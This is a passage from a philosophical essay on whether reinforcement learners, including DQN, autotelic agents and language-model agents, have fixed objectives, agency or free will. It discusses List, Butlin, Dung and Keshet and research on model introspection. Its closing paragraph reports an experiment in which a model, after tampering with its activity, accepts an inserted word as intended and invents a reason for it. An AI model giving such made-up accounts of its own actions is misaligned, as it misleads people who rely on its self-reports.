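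Sripada (2026) presents evidence for part of this picture in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He argues that people compare very different goods, such as food, safety and friendship, on a single scale of value. Brain imaging studies have found regions whose activity rises with the expected value of what people see. The same regions respond to many kinds of goods, including moral outcomes, and their activity predicts what people choose. Models that add up value across attributes, such as the cost, safety and style of a car, also predict people's choices and how long they take to make them. Sripada also argues, on theoretical grounds, that storing every trade-off between dissimilar goods separately would be extremely complicated for a brain.

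He claims only that the common scale applies very broadly, and accepts that there may be important exceptions. For example, if people sometimes keep promises by following a rule, without weighing what the promise is worth, RL incompatibilism might not apply to promises.

Sripada can limit this escape by distinguishing two levels of choice. A person may use value to decide which of her mental systems or rules to rely on, even if the rule she picks does not weigh values. In experiments he describes, people relied more on planning when accurate choices earned larger rewards, but only if planning made their choices more accurate. This suggests that they compared the benefits of planning with the effort it took. A doctor who never treats patients without their consent might therefore be following a rule that she keeps because it has served her well.

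Sripada's answer to some critics raises a more serious difficulty for the argument. The critics say that policy-gradient methods do without value, because an agent trained this way need not compare values when it decides. Like Fox and Loewenstein, Sripada disagrees, and he points out that these methods still use a common scale of value during learning. This may well save the common currency view, but it weakens the premise about cheese. An agent that uses value only while learning has no value function when it chooses, so it can't choose knowingly in Sripada's sense.

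He could say instead that a fully trained agent of this kind will eventually do whatever brings the most reward. He notes that in many realistic environments, both kinds of algorithm reach the same conclusions after enough learning. But people get little practice at rare and important choices. Suppose Mara's teachers rewarded honesty throughout her childhood. The first time she could profit from a serious fraud, she might refuse out of habit and conviction, although the fraud would have brought her more reward. She would know what she was doing, and by her own standards she would have made no mistake. In her case, the reward function would be a training criterion, and she would have acted well without maximizing reward.

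The evidence for a common currency also doesn't show that the basis of reward is fixed. A brain region whose activity rises with value would behave the same way whether people inherited their deepest values, learned them or chose them. Sripada's article takes a prespecified reward function as part of the reinforcement-learning framework, and most of its evidence concerns how people compare options once they have those values.

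### Blame, regret and the experience of choosing

Rehn, in *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also treats people as reward-maximising learners. But he thinks responsibility survives, because its purpose is to influence future behaviour. When a court punishes a fraudster, both she and others come to expect less reward from fraud. Rehn compares this with the way a single learner works out which of its actions to repeat.

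On this view, it can be appropriate to punish the doctor in the general case above, because the loss of 5 would have stopped her. She would then be responsible by Sripada's definition. To keep his conclusion, he has to use "truly" responsible to mean that she *deserves* praise or blame whether or not it does any good. Many people do mean this, and a purely forward-looking view has trouble explaining why we should not punish an innocent person if everyone believed she was guilty and punishing her would deter others.

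The argument has less to do with what Mara feels when she chooses between medicine and music, because she need not think she would deserve blame for either. While she is deciding, she does not yet have an accurate value function, so she can't infer from Sripada's premises what she will choose. Her own weighing can still settle the choice if those premises are true.

These arguments do count against Mara's sense that she is deciding what to care about at the deepest level, but no more than the fixed-objective model already did. A thorough sceptic about responsibility could accept that music is her own goal and that she pursues it for its own sake, and deny only that she deserves credit for it.

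The argument bears more directly on people who feel responsible for their choice of a life. Suppose Mara, at fifty, blames herself for choosing music, because her family has been poor ever since. If Sripada is right, she does not deserve to suffer for that choice. She could still regret it and use what she learned from it when her daughter asks whether to become a violinist.

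## Applying the same tests to artificial learning agents

Nobody can look up Mara's reward function, so the claim that she has a fixed one depends on indirect evidence. Artificial learners are easier to inspect because engineers wrote down the objective they used in training, though a system does not necessarily aim at the objective it was trained on.

### What makes a trained system an agent

Some programs that learn do not seem to be agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it received the right label after each picture and was adjusted slightly to make that label more likely next time. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN received only the screen and the score, not the right move, and each move it made affected what appeared on the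 screen next.

Butlin argues that this makes DQN an agent. On his view, an agent has learned to act as it does partly because of what its actions make possible later. Suppose that in some game, firing at once scores 3 points and ends the round, while fetching a key scores nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, three attempts at the longer route change the program's estimates like this:

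| Attempt | Estimate for opening the chest | Estimate for fetching the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |

On the second attempt, for example, the program's estimate for the key rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, because its estimate for the chest is already 5. After the third attempt, the estimate for the key exceeds the 3 points for firing. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because the labels it assigns don't affect which picture comes next.

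On this argument, whether a system is an agent depends partly on its history. Engineers could train a second program to copy DQN exactly by giving it DQN's move for each screen. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because its training did not depend on where the moves lead. DQN remains an agent even after engineers switch off its learning, since what it learned still explains its moves. Two programs with identical behaviour can therefore differ in whether they are agents, and Mele's view of Ann and Beth has a similar consequence for people. *Interrogating artificial agency* also holds that deciding whether a system is an agent requires looking at how it works as well as how it behaves.

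Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, thinks that programs that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only a kind of calculation. He thinks it would be enough for an agent to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act for reasons.

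Dung also doubts that a single line divides agents from everything else. He describes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- *Goal-directedness*: the system seeks certain states in many situations and despite disturbances.
- *Autonomy*: it starts acting without a prompt, and relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without someone else's help.
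- *Planning*: it has learned to take steps that pay off later, over a shorter or longer period.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so it may be impossible to say which of two systems is more of an agent. None of the five dimensions requires a system to have chosen its own objective.

### A game-playing system with one score

DQN's objective is the discounted game score, and nothing DQN does can change it. It chooses moves by estimating how much future score each will bring. The score is therefore both its training criterion and its target, so DQN fits the fixed-objective model about as well as anything could.

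An observer might say that the program has taken up the goal of getting the key. But DQN works from habit, like Rigoli's lever-pressing rats, and has no separate record of why the key is worth fetching. R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin describes, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward for each situation. Changing the chest's entry in the second table would immediately change the program's plan. A program like this would have a subgoal in a fuller sense, though still only as a means to the score.

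DQN also shows that replacing an objective is different from choosing one. Engineers trained it separately on each game, and learning a new game wiped out its ability to play the old one. Its reward function changed every time, but DQN did not choose the change. It also had no preference about which score should drive its behavior, which makes it a wanton in Frankfurt's terms.

### An agent that makes up its own goals

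An autotelic agent selects its own goals, but it selects them by a fixed rule. Suppose an agent in a simulated room full of toys is getting better at stacking blocks and can already roll a ball well. If the rule favours learning progress, the agent practises with the blocks. If an engineer rewrites the rule to favour high success rates, the agent rolls the ball.

It was hard to say where the series of higher-order objectives might end in Mara's case, but for this agent we can find the end in the code. The agent may score higher than DQN on Dung's autonomy dimension because the engineer need not have thought of either goal. However, the engineer's rule still explains which goal the agent adopts.

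Like Gershman's agent, it does not have to aim at the higher standard while it pursues a goal. But it would not stay attached to the blocks once it stopped making progress, whereas Kate remained devoted after her husband died.

### A language-model agent

A *language model* begins by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model with only this training is not an agent. Its predictions in training never affect the text that follows, so it cannot learn to choose a word for what that word makes possible.

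Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. The model writes its own responses, people or automatic tests score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This seems to meet Butlin's condition, particularly when the model trains on tasks with many steps, because early steps can then get credit for later success.

Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it memory and tools. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes a cycle in which such agents form a goal, plan, act, reflect and revise. Dung found no minimal autonomy or efficacy in a chatbot that only answers prompts. An agent with tools, however, can send messages, change files and keep working for a long time after one instruction.

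Suppose Mara asks such an agent to raise money for her youth orchestra. It considers a raffle, settles on a benefit concert and writes to several halls. Usually, it receives no reward while it works, and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same. Reward was the criterion used to train the agent, but we would need further evidence to show that the agent also aims at reward.

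The agent chooses the concert over the raffle based on Mara's request, as the model interprets it, and on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training. If Mara decides that the orchestra needs players more than money, the agent's goal changes immediately, without new training.

A language-model agent that refuses to deceive donors when told to does not have the fixed objective of following its instructions, even if each new instruction is treated as a change in its state, like thirst in Mara. A defender of a fixed objective can add the refusals to it, but unless he specifies them beforehand, he is fitting the objective to the behaviour. There may also be no single quantity that explains what a model does, since the same request in different words can produce a different result. The language-model agent therefore gives much weaker support than DQN to the idea that a learner must have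 a fixed target, although its training objective is just as explicit.

The agent has more to decide if Mara gives it a free afternoon and tells it to do something worthwhile. Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the game Minecraft, also proposes its own tasks. Its designers prompted the underlying model to discover as many different things as possible, so its higher-order objective was a phrase in English. Without such a phrase, the goal has to come from the model's learned tendencies.

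Chance also affects which project the agent names. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "concert" has a probability of 0.6 and "raffle" has 0.4. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the agent names the concert 60% of the time. At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the program always picks the most likely word, the agent names the concert every time.

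Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this kind of randomness does not amount to choice. That seems right, for the same reason that randomness did not help Sripada's cheese agent. However, the 0.6 and 0.4 might come from comparing concerts with raffles, and if so, the comparison would be the better candidate for a choice.

### Functional free will

In *Can AI systems have free will*, List (2025) proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will. A system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts on something like beliefs and desires. It must also have alternative possibilities, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does.

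Mara's fund-raising agent could meet the last condition, but only if it would not have written to the halls without the aim of raising money, and would still have written to them with the same aim in similar circumstances. It would fail if replacing "raise money" with "collect funds" made it do something unrelated.

It is harder to see how a deterministic program could meet the condition about alternatives. According to List, what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "the program aims to raise money and a hall is free" fits an enormous number of exact states of the computer. Some of these may lead to a concert and others to a raffle, so both are possible given the description, even if each exact state allows only one.

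A rough description of a die in the air also leaves open which of its six sides it will land on, so List also requires good reason to explain the system as an agent that chooses. He accepts that such an agent can be predictable. For example, his friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict what he will order, but he could still order wine. Mara's choice of medicine at 81 over music at 70 would be free in this sense too.

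List sets out three conditions but does not say whether any current system meets them. In 2025 Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied them to Voyager and to Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his conclusion that both seem to meet all three. According to his abstract, reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2025), the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Martela calls this *functional* free will because an observer can judge it from outside, and he does not think it is enough for moral responsibility. List avoids the label because it suggests a lesser kind of freedom.

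The word "only" is hard to justify. Explaining Voyager by its goals is convenient, but that does not rule out every other explanation. List faces a related difficulty with chess computers. *Instrumental Robots* argues that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, probably has states that function as beliefs and desires. List replies that a simple chess program does not have free will, because we can explain it just as well as a device that maps each position to a move. He thinks a system may have free will once explaining it that way becomes practically infeasible.

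But better tools for explaining a system's inner workings might seem to take away its free will without changing the system. List can answer that successfully explaining the system as an agent that makes choices is only evidence of free will, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The system's freedom then doesn't depend on our tools, but our failure to find a simpler explanation is fairly weak evidence that it is free.

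It is also uncertain whether language models have beliefs and desires. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues for attributing them on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour, as we do when we say that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns for animals believes eating meat is wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* denies that these models have unified beliefs or intentions. MacBride's thesis *Choice Paralysis* (2023) argues that, because intentional content is indeterminate, List's accounts of intentional agency and alternative possibilities do not adequately explain free will. Language models illustrate this problem, since it may be unclear whether Mara's agent aims to raise money or to write what a good fund-raiser would write, and its behaviour could be the same either way.

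Keshet objects that language models lack something that no pattern of behaviour can provide. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models' outputs, and that the models cannot take their actions as their own. As part of the argument, Keshet describes training as next-word prediction in which the model never works from its own outputs. This description is outdated, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, which does use the model's outputs. It is much harder to settle whether a model's states mean anything to the model.

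*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* raises the objection closest to Mara's problem. It argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the free will needed for responsibility. That kind of free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals. List's conditions indeed don't address where a system's goals came from, so a system could meet them all with an objective it can never revise. But if the fixed-objective model is true of people, Mara cannot revise hers either, so anyone who uses this objection against machines has to show that people are different.

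### Selecting a goal, representing it as open, and feeling free

Selecting goals and representing one's options as open are separate abilities, and a machine can have either without the other. R-Max compares several possible futures before it acts, but it doesn't select goals. A simple autotelic agent does select goals, but it may do so by picking the one with the highest number in a list, without modeling what would happen if it picked another.

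A language model can write "I could organise a concert or a raffle" without using either possibility in its decision. To test whether it uses them, researchers could alter its internal representation of one option, for instance by making the raffle seem illegal, and see whether its choice changes.

Neither ability shows that a machine feels anything. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and points out that a system could have free will without experiencing it. Dung also leaves consciousness out of his account of acting for reasons, though he grants that this may be a mistake. *The Pragmatist Approach* cites research suggesting that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. This is evidence about how people use the concept of free will, not about whether a given robot is conscious.

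### What a model's report of choosing is worth

Mara's agent might produce the sentence "I freely chose the concert." This is weak evidence that it did, because the model learned to write from people's descriptions of their own choices and could produce the sentence without anything like choosing. Suppose the probability of the sentence is 90% if the agent compared the options and 85% if it did not. Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 that it compared them should raise that only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 0.51. A denial is also weak evidence, since developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

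Self-reports are stronger evidence when researchers can check them. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A second model predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model did, even though the second had been trained on that behaviour. This suggests the first model had some information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal, but the result held only for simple tasks.

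Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to Mara's situation in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to make choices, such as between flats, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. The models could not have learned these weights from human writing, and the training examples showed only choices. Yet the models could report the weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports. So a model can sometimes describe the standard it uses to choose, which Mara may be unable to do. But the researchers had given the models that standard, so the models' ability to report it accurately doesn't show that they chose it.

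In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether language models can accurately report their passing internal states. He inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, though it rarely reported one when he had inserted nothing.

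Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned ownership, which Keshet says these models lack. Lindsey put an unrelated word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for saying it. Its answers thus depended partly on its own earlier states, which is more than Keshet's description allows. But the answers that accepted the word as intended were false, because Lindsey had put it there.
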